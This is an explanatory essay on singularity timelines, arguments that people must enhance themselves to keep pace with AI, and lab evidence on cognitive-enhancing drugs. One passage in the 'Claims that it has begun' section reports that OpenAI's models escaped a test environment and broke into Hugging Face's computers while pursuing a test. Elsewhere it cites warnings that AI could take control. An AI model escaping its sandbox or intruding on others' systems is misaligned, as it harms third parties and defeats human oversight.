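People who disagree about when the singularity will come are often predicting different events. Some mean human-level AI and others mean superintelligence. The singularity might arrive with either of them or years later, depending on whether it means accelerating change, an event horizon or an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil, for instance, predicts the singularity 16 years after human-level AI.

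Until about 2012 the best-known dates came from individuals. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom then polled four groups, mostly AI researchers, in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences several times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might reach superintelligence within three years. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times. Forecasts also come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter them, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a panel of experts along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

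| Forecast | Event | Date given | Basis | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Superintelligence | Probably by 2000 | Personal judgement | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI on a supercomputer | By 2010 | Price of computing | Hardware arrived, the AI didn't |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, leading to the singularity | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trends | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then machines far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Price of computing | Open |
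| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | Computing trends | Open |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | Even chance by 2040–2050 | Expert opinion | Open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines better than people at every task | Even chance by 2061 | Expert opinion | Open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | Even chance by 2047 | Expert opinion | Open |
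| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 as the likeliest year | Trends and war games | Open, but behind schedule in July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Human-level AI, strictly defined | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Panel opinion | Open |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, then general AI | August 2028, then October 2032 | Public forecasts | Open |
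| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers | 2027 | METR's report and several models | Open |

### Why expert panels give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the Metaculus forecasters, whose dates seem decades apart, answered very different questions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did so in hundreds of occupations would still fall short if it failed in one. The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including a school-leavers' maths exam and an old Atari game. The site's harder question adds a longer conversation test and the assembly of a model car, and the forecast date is four years later.

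The panel's dates, including its median of 2050, also assume that most of the experts will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. Without this assumption, the median would be later still.

People may also confuse what machines can do with what employers will let them do. In 2023 Grace's respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when she asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace told respondents to ignore how long adoption would take, but some may have thought of licensing rules or of patients who want a human doctor. The 69-year gap also suggests that many had no settled view. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in her 2022 survey.

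Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's forecasts and the July forecasts on Metaculus were also made before METR reported in November that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Surveys have also asked about the intelligence explosion. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Grace asked authors from two major 2015 conferences about the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 12 per cent thought this argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct,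 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely".

In her 2023 survey, slightly more than half of respondents again chose "about even" or better. Researchers had by then moved their dates for human-level AI much earlier, but they were still split over what would happen next. The argument for an explosion does not depend on a date, so a researcher who expects AI to take over research only in 2060 can still expect an explosion when it does.

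### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Many readers took this as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note to explain that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. These views are consistent, because a forecaster can think superintelligence is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, but still more likely than not to come after 2027.

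In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the February grade relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, the speed-up AI gave to programmers was 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80 per cent of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

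The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later before moving them earlier again. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*, mainly because it better accounted for how AI would automate AI research. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

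By April the group had again moved its dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because nobody knew what METR time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They estimated how many times as fast AI makes programmers, subtracted one, and measured how quickly the result doubles. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the result is 1, and the next three doublings make them three, five and nine times as fast. They still had to guess how large a speed-up would amount to full automation, and their dates moved only slightly.

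METR's report then changed their minds within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's own median forecast for its arrival had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

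The five-month figure comes from comparing METR's estimate of AI's contribution with the contribution *AI 2027* had described for that date. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) misread it as the group moving its timeline forward by five months. Progress could be behind the scenario in July and ahead of it in November because the July grade also covered many other measures.

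The group reached its new date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth testing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing help that each extra point of capability gives researchers | July or December 2027 |
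| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Take the existing model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Some of that data is employees' opinions about their own productivity, which METR considered very weak evidence.

The last method also relies on a part of the forecasters' model that they had thought improbable. The group estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The method keeps only the runs that match, but the forecasters did not yet know why the rest had failed. They tested several explanations without reaching a strong conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might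 have made mistakes.

Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under", in *Quickly, There's No Time* on the blog thezvi. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further than the AI Futures group, saying that AI systems could take control within six to twelve months.

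Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts confuse tidy tests with real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than one would expect from *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart. This is better evidence about useful research than another test score. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, so he could not show that its research had not sped up.

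The forecasters' condition was that companies would not deliberately slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. If companies do slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, and nobody will be able to tell whether they would have been right.

### Claims that it has begun

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had started. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman from a podcast released on 25 July: "We’re now, like, in the singularity." ABC explained the term as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is close to the explosion sense. But Altman also spoke of "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point, which fits the accelerating-change sense. He had already written in a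 June 2025 essay that humanity was past the event horizon.

Altman was enthusiastic in the remarks ABC quoted, but he gave no measurements. He said people at OpenAI used to talk about this moment at lunch, though not very seriously, and that it would be "hugely positive". He also criticized the "terrifying" visions of rival companies. OpenAI depends on investors to pay for enormous data centres, so its chief executive has an interest in persuading them that the decisive moment has come.

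A few days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident suggested that AI could be hard to control, but the models were trying to complete a test, not to build better successors.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with OpenAI, also said in July that the singularity had arrived. His statement alone fits any of the three senses. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the singularity's start to 1 January 2026.

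Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a fuller case on 17 October in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. This is the accelerating-change sense of the term, though Clark titled the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted Vinge on machines that create still more intelligent ones.

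Clark argued that AI could reverse the long fall in research productivity. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, and biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and find drug candidates. AI could also operate laboratory equipment remotely. He imagined each human scientist directing hundreds or thousands of AI scientists. The world has about ten million researchers, and he thought it might one day have a billion virtual ones.

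These examples show AI contributing to research in several fields, which is new and important. They don't show that science as a whole has sped up, and Clark predicted only that the pace "will speed up" in the coming years. By his own definition, he had evidence for a possible cause of the singularity but not yet for the singularity itself.

Clark also presented an Anthropic scenario in which American output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030 under certain conditions. He admits that this "sounds very outlandish" in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) calls the scenario extreme and "singularity-esque", and gives the starting point as 30.77 trillion dollars.

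The increase is 43 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year over four years. If 2 percentage points of that were inflation, real growth would be about 7 per cent a year. That rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is well below Nordhaus's 20 per cent threshold for an economic singularity and Davidson's 30 per cent for explosive growth. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an earlier interview on Conversations with Tyler, Clark predicted growth of only 3 to 5 per cent because he thought the physical world was slow to change.

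The scenario assumes that the technology keeps improving, so it isn't evidence that AI will transform science. Clark added that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, but this doesn't show that the growth will happen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) contrasts the lecture with an IMF staff note, which concludes that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains.

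Clark had a lot of money at stake. 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026) reports that *Forbes* estimated his fortune at 15.5 billion dollars in September. When he spoke, Anthropic was expected to go public within weeks at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars, according to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*. The shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17 per cent above the offer price.

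But he held this belief before he made his fortune. In 2016, when he was leaving his job as a reporter at Bloomberg, he told a colleague that AI mattered more than anything else. In the lecture, he also warned about biological and cyber weapons and asked for strict rules. This is an unusual way to promote a share sale, although warning about a product's dangers also draws attention to how powerful it is.

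Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In an interview at Stanford University published by McDowell (2026), he said that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that it had not yet arrived. He had used the same image in May at Google's developer conference, where the company promotes its products.

In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis said he expected human-level AI around 2030, possibly 2029. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which AI makes engineers more productive but does not yet improve on its own. This puts him closest to the explosion sense, and his evidence fits his modest claim. He admitted that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously.

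A blogger who writes about forecasting at Telling the Future did not know whether a singularity was approaching and worried more about the next few years, when large numbers of AI agents could do serious damage without being superintelligent.

### The forecasters' record

Good's predicted date was completely wrong. In 1988, Moravec forecast the growth of computing power quite well but misjudged what it would achieve. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power well before 2010, but nobody had software that could use that power to think like a person.

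In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from amateurs'. If people keep predicting the same wait whatever the year, their dates probably reflect habit more than evidence.

These failures justify doubt about anyone's exact date, but they don't show that the event will never come. The record is also lopsided, because as long as human-level AI has not arrived, only forecasts that set it too early can be proven wrong. Someone who said in 1990 that it would take until 2200 may turn out to be just as wrong as Good, but nobody can know that yet.

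Several forecasts will soon be easier to judge. Anthropic officially expected "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attributes the same forecast to Clark and Amodei and gives it about a 6 per cent chance. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, and the period Vinge predicted ends at the close of 2030.

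The most recent forecasters have better evidence than Moravec had, because they can extrapolate from how much AI already helps researchers. But they still have to guess how much help would make the researchers unnecessary.

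## 1993 to 2026: The argument that people must enhance themselves to keep up

If AI may soon do the work of the best human researchers, people have to decide how to respond. Some writers conclude that people will have to change their own brains and bodies. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone or something will become far more capable than ordinary people.
2. People who fall far behind will lose something they can't do without, such as their livelihood or their say over the future.
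3. Enhancement would let them keep up, and nothing else would.
4. So people must enhance themselves.

The argument changes depending on who or what is ahead. In the competitive version, other people are ahead, and a lawyer takes a drug because rival lawyers take it. In the machine version, AI systems are ahead, and the lawyer needs an implant to do any work that clients would still pay for. In the merging version, people join with machines so that the most capable minds remain partly human and under human control.

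A drug that made a lawyer slightly sharper might help her win cases against rival lawyers, but it would not help her compete with a machine that worked a thousand times faster. Evidence for one version of the argument that people must enhance themselves to keep up is therefore often irrelevant to the others.

### Vinge's other road

Vinge's 1993 essay contains the beginnings of all three versions. He thought laws could not stop the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large "economic, military, even artistic" advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. But he hoped people might take part in the change through intelligence amplification.

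He used the term broadly, to cover any improvement in how people get and share information. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams that combined people and computers, and ways to use a computer without sitting in front of one, as people now do with phones.

Direct links to the brain came last on his list. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. Adding a fast channel beyond the brain's existing ones would be much harder. It might require hardware in place while the brain formed in the embryo, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

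Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building pure AI, but he admitted that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, though those who stayed unaltered could only hope that the enhanced would treat them well.

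To reduce the danger, Vinge suggested in his 2005 talk that governments encourage public research on amplification, since they can't ban secret military research on it, and that as many people as possible share the benefits.

### A game for two people

The competitive version is the easiest to work out exactly. Suppose Ann and Bo compete for the same promotions, and each can take an enhancing drug or abstain. In each pair of numbers, the first is how well Ann ends up and the second is how well Bo does.

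| | Bo abstains | Bo enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ann abstains | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Ann enhances | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Bo abstains, Ann gets 6 by enhancing and 5 by abstaining. If Bo enhances, she gets 3 by enhancing and 2 by abstaining. Whatever Bo does, Ann does better by enhancing, and the same is true for him. They therefore both enhance and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had abstained. The drug gives each of them only a positional advantage, which disappears when the other takes it too, leaving both with the cost and the side effects.

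Suppose the drug also has a benefit that doesn't depend on being ahead. Perhaps Ann enjoys learning languages and now learns them faster. The payoff for anyone who enhances then rises by 3.

| | Bo abstains | Bo enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ann abstains | 5, 5 | 2, 9 |
| Ann enhances | 9, 2 | 6, 6 |

Ann and Bo still both enhance, but they now end up with 6 each instead of the 5 they would have had if neither had enhanced. With these numbers, any absolute gain above 2 leaves them both better off. With a gain of 1, they also both enhance, but end up worse off than before. So everyone taking a drug doesn't show that it makes them better off as a group.

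Risk can also keep the race from starting. If each of them lost more than 1 extra point by enhancing, neither would do it. Brain surgery may be too risky in this way for healthy people. Only about a hundred people in the world have received an implanted brain–computer interface, all in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Will Biederman, who is developing a wearable alternative, says in the article that nobody really wants a hole in their skull.

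In their 2009 article "Cognitive Enhancement: Methods, Ethics, Regulatory Challenges", Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued that a good memory or a creative mind is usually worth having even if everyone else has one. They also argued that society would benefit, since people could solve urgent problems more easily if they were smarter. This is a good reply to the claim that enhancement only helps people compete with each other, but the balance between competition and wider benefits may differ from one use to another. The same drug might help a chemist find a new medicine and help two students compete for one university place.

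### Pressure at work and unequal access

Nobody forces Ann to enhance in either game. But if Bo enhances and she doesn't, her payoff is 2 instead of 5, so his choice has made staying unenhanced much worse for her. This is indirect coercion, and it can happen even if employers never ask who has enhanced themselves.

In a hypothetical office, everyone handles 10 cases a day. Half the staff start taking a drug and handle 12, which raises the average to 11. If the manager makes the average the new target, the others have to add about 48 minutes to an eight-hour day. Once everyone takes the drug, the target may rise to 12 for the same pay. The office gets more done, but the gain goes to the firm or its customers, and the workers bear the side effects. *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*, an opinion article in Scientific American, raises a similar worry that overworked people would be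 pushed even harder if everyone could get such drugs.

One could reply that literacy creates the same pressure. An adult who can't read is at a huge disadvantage, largely because almost everyone else can, yet few people want to go back to a world where most can't. So pressure alone doesn't make an enhancement bad. The comparison is less reassuring about drugs and implants, because learning to read doesn't involve surgery, side effects or buying a new version every few years.

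Access is a separate problem. Scientific American predicts that wealthier people will get the best drugs and devices first. In both games, someone who can't afford enhancement or can't have it for medical reasons gets a payoff of 2 if the other player enhances.

Vinge's remedy of sharing the benefits widely works well in the second game, where it brings both players to 6. In the first, giving the drug to Bo as well as Ann raises him only from 2 to 3 and lowers her from 6 to 3. This is fairer, but both would be better off if neither had the drug. Equal access is therefore a good remedy only for enhancements with a large enough absolute benefit.

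### Enhancements that go out of date

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued that even enhancements with absolute benefits could trap people. If enhancements improved as quickly as phones and computers, a person's enhancement would look clunky within five years and embarrassingly out of date within ten.

Suppose that each year's enhancement is 10 per cent better than the last and that people get theirs at 20. By the time they are 30, the new 20-year-olds have one about 2.6 times as good. People are now at their peak compared with others for 20 or 30 years, but Sparrow suggested that this period might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would have to work furiously during that time to prepare for the decline. He called this an "enhanced rat race". Even people who had only wanted a better memory for its own sake would have to compete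 with younger people.

Sparrow agreed that people could upgrade some enhancements, for example by swapping one drug for another or buying a better exoskeleton. But parents can choose an embryo's genes only once. Some implants might work well only if surgeons fit them while a child's brain is still developing, as with the devices that let deaf children hear. Surgery can also leave scars that make the next operation harder. Even if a government paid for everyone's first enhancement, it would have to upgrade the whole population every few years to keep people equal.

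Parents would face an especially unpleasant choice, because waiting would allow their child to have a better enhancement, but if they waited too long the child would get none.

An outdated enhancement can even be worse than none. Sparrow imagined someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer went out of business and the batteries were no longer available, that person would be worse off than someone who had never had the implant.

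The first people with brain implants already know that better ones will follow. *The Merge*, Vance's story in LIFE magazine, describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to get an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Vance points out that Arbaugh's implant would by definition be the worst the company ever made. It was still well worth having, because it let him use a computer without holding a stick in his mouth. A healthy person would gain much less from an early model and might do better to wait.

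Sparrow's argument depends on the pace of change. If enhancements improved only over decades, he thought people might accept being overtaken, much as they accept growing old. He also set aside the possibility of a singularity because it invites so much speculation. His critics could object that better-enhanced people might create enough wealth or useful knowledge to make everyone better off. Sparrow accepted this possibility but doubted that they would share enough. He also thought that people who became richer might still be less happy if they kept comparing themselves with those above them.

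### Keeping up with machines

Keeping up through enhancement is much harder when the competitors are machines. If machine performance doubled every four months, machines would match a one-time 20 per cent improvement from a drug in about a month. People would then need another 20 per cent improvement roughly every month to keep pace. These figures are illustrative. Four months is close to some recent estimates of how quickly AI's time horizon doubles, but nobody has a single scale for measuring the overall performance of people and machines.

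Much larger gains wouldn't last long either. Doubling human performance would let people keep up for four more months. Kurzweil has predicted that merging with computers will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. At the same rate, a one-time gain of that size would add less than seven years.

Robin Hanson argued against Vinge in 1998 that improvements to minds also face diminishing returns, which would make continual gains even harder. People have already gained from writing, schools, coffee and search engines. Brain implants are new enough that easy gains may remain, and AI could help researchers find them. But people would have trouble overtaking AI if progress in human enhancement depended on it.

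A small gain in human ability can still be valuable when machines are fast. In the bridge-building firm, after ten years of ever faster design software, making the inspectors 20 per cent faster would have raised output by almost 20 per cent. An employer might pay a great deal for that. But the inspectors still wouldn't be keeping up with the software, and they would lose their value as soon as machines could inspect bridges too.

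Kurzweil has a better answer. If part of a person's thinking ran on computers, that enhancement could keep improving as fast as AI did. He proposes that tiny robots in the brain would make the connection. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a sceptical review of his ideas, notes that nobody has yet invented them and that Kurzweil considers injecting billions of them "noninvasive". In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose, which a headset would control. IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes him as saying "we want to merge the smartphone with the brain". He said that phones and similar devices slow people's access to AI.

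Even with such a connection, the living brain might remain the slow part. If a tenth of each task still had to go through the brain at its old speed, the work could go at most ten times faster, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If no part of the task had to go through the brain, the machine could do the work alone, and the person would be carried along without contributing.

A former OpenAI researcher's optimistic forecast shows the difficulty. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes her new company's plan to turn thoughts into text with a headband. She hopes this will make AI feel like an extension of oneself, not a colleague one struggles to keep up with. She imagines a working morning in 2027, when an AI agent has been building software for more than a day. She spends about ten seconds on each chart or paragraph, and the headband sends her reactions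 to the agent as instructions. This would save her much typing, but the agent would still have to wait for her to read and decide.

Chess has tested Vinge's idea of teams that combine a person and a computer. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a public match in which each player had a computer's help. For some years a good human player with a computer could beat a computer on its own. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little. Most work is messier than chess, and human judgement may remain useful in it for much longer. But chess shows that people who can help today's machines may not be able to help better ones.

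### Merging to stay in control

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman argued for merging with machines more as a way to avoid conflict than to raise productivity. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about one another. He defined merging loosely, including both electrodes in the brain and very close friendship with a chatbot.

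Merging might not bring that peace. Human beings are already one species, and they fight over power constantly. Merged people could do the same. The argument also depends on AI systems wanting to dominate. If their makers can build systems that don't, the reason to merge largely disappears.

Another problem is that Altman's own examples of the merge involve people losing control. He thought it had already begun because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. A direct link between brains and computers could make this worse, because information could also flow into the brain. Bashkansky's company, Conduit, intends to move from reading thoughts to writing information into the brain, according to NDTV Profit's *After AI, Mind Reading Is The Next Big Thing For Silicon Valley*.

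Musk's argument is about the speed of communication. In a September 2026 interview, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that people put out at most about 100 bits a second, while computers exchange trillions. He said that even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like talking to a tree. He concluded that anything that speeds up human communication will improve alignment, meaning how well AI systems do what people want. He admitted that present implants are far too slow.

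By his figures, a computer at a trillion bits a second is ten billion times faster than a person, so an implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave them ten million times slower than the computer. People are also limited by how fast they can understand information, which a faster connection alone wouldn't change. By Vinge's estimate, the optic nerve carries about a million bits a second, yet most people read only about four words in that time because they can't understand them any faster.

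A better link between people and machines might still help people explain what they want. But people often don't know exactly what they want, and they disagree with one another. Communicating quickly with a machine also doesn't make it obey.

NDTV Profit summarizes an earlier version of Musk's argument, from 2017, in which he hoped that AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex does most of our reasoning, and the limbic system is an older part of the brain involved in emotion and basic drives. The comparison is hopeful because the cortex often helps satisfy the drives of the limbic system. But the two evolved together over millions of years, and the cortex still overrides the limbic system at times, such as when someone resists food to stick to a diet.

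Musk has also become less hopeful that people can control AI. In August 2026 he told staff at the coding company Cursor that people would eventually be unable to control AI models, The Information reported. He said it was therefore important for his own company to build advanced AI before its competitors did. If he is right, merging with AI can't preserve human control, though it might still give people some influence.

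Many of the people who say merging will be necessary or very valuable stand to profit from it. Musk has Neuralink, Kurzweil advises Subsense, and Bashkansky works for Conduit. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain interfaces and raised about 252 million dollars in its first funding round. OpenAI, Altman's main company, invested in Merge Labs, and its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), explains why. It makes the much more modest, and more believable, claim that brain interfaces will give people an easier and more natural way to use AI, and doesn't argue that people need one to stay in control.

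Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, doubts that people should want to keep up by these means. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he objected to "radical enhancement", which raises human abilities far beyond what is now possible. He argued that much of what people value matters to them because they are human. Someone whose mind had changed enough might no longer care about the friendships and projects that the change was supposed to protect. Vinge raised a similar worry when he asked what fellow feeling a mind that had grown without limit could have for the person it once was.

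One reply is that people already change a great deal as they grow up, and few adults want their childhood interests back. But a child grows into a kind of life that other people already know well. A candidate for radical enhancement could not ask anyone who had been through it, and might not be able to undo it. Agar did not object to modest improvements, so his argument doesn't rule out a drug that makes someone a little more alert.

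Agar also argued, more cautiously, against replacing the brain itself. If Searle is right about computers and minds, a person who gradually replaced their brain cells with electronics might end up as an unconscious machine, even if its output still included reports of feeling fine. Agar thought that even a small chance of this made the replacement too risky. His argument applies to the later stages of enhancement that Kurzweil envisions, but not to an implant that leaves the brain working as before.

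Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and claims that the merge Altman describes, if successful, would mean the extinction of humanity. This is plausible if everyone eventually became something very different, but it doesn't follow if some people remained as they are or if merging includes friendship with a chatbot, as Altman allowed.

### Collective limits

Ann and Bo could escape the first game by agreeing that neither will enhance. They would need to enforce the agreement, because each gains 1 point by breaking it, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than 1 point would remove the temptation, but if inspectors caught only one offender in ten, it would have to be more than 10. In the second game, each gains 4 points by enhancing, so a ban would need penalties four times as high, and it would leave both worse off. Limits are therefore easier to enforce,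 and more worthwhile, when the benefit is mostly positional.

Sparrow suggested that people might collectively ban enhancements that users can't update. A ban would restrict individual freedom, but he pointed out that people also want the freedom to live without enhancement, which they may lose if everyone around them enhances. A person might accept an implant if it were available and still prefer that nobody could have one.

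Vinge had argued that banning a technology only lets someone else develop it first. Sparrow replied that societies have often failed to develop technologies they knew how to build, and that governments already steer research by choosing what to fund and forbid. The enhancements that worried Sparrow most, such as implants and genetic changes, are among the easiest to regulate within one country, though patients could still travel abroad. Surgeons would have to fit the implants, and governments already license surgeons. Pills are harder to police, as the black market for stimulants at universities shows.

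If machines were pulling ahead, limits on people wouldn't help, and the alternative would be to limit the machines. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that this would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. The need for such surveillance and coercion is a serious objection to limiting machines, but it doesn't show that fusion would work.

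Altman has moved towards supporting limits on AI. In 2017 he wrote that the joint evolution of people and AI "probably cannot be stopped", though he also called for worldwide coordination. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

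The proposal leaves out the hardest details: what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity alone doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people or whether people can still supervise it.

The proposal would also change the purpose of human enhancement, because making people more capable would raise the limit on AI. Suppose the rule allowed AI to be ten times as capable as people, on some agreed scale. If people became 20 per cent more capable, companies could build AI that was 20 per cent more capable too, and people would be no closer to catching up. Someone would have to decide which people to count. If the limit were based on the most enhanced people, everyone else would fall further behind both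 them and AI.

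## 2002 to 2026: What drugs, training and implants have achieved

The argument that people must enhance themselves to keep up assumes that they can. Researchers have tested this on thousands of healthy people, mostly by giving them a pill or brain training and measuring their memory, attention or reasoning. Much less is known about whether implants can enhance healthy people, because the people who have them are patients.

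### Stimulants in the laboratory

Healthy people who want a drug to help them think mostly choose modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people very sleepy during the day, and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Most of the participants were in their twenties, and the analysis covers only single doses.

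The studies used many different tests, so Roberts and colleagues put the results on a common scale, the standardized mean difference. This is the average score on the drug minus the average on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. The standard deviation of IQ scores is 15 points, so a standardized mean difference of 0.2 would equal 3 IQ points.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95 per cent range | Share of the placebo group that an average drug-taker outscores |
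|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 55% |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 58% |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 58%, but the effect could be zero |

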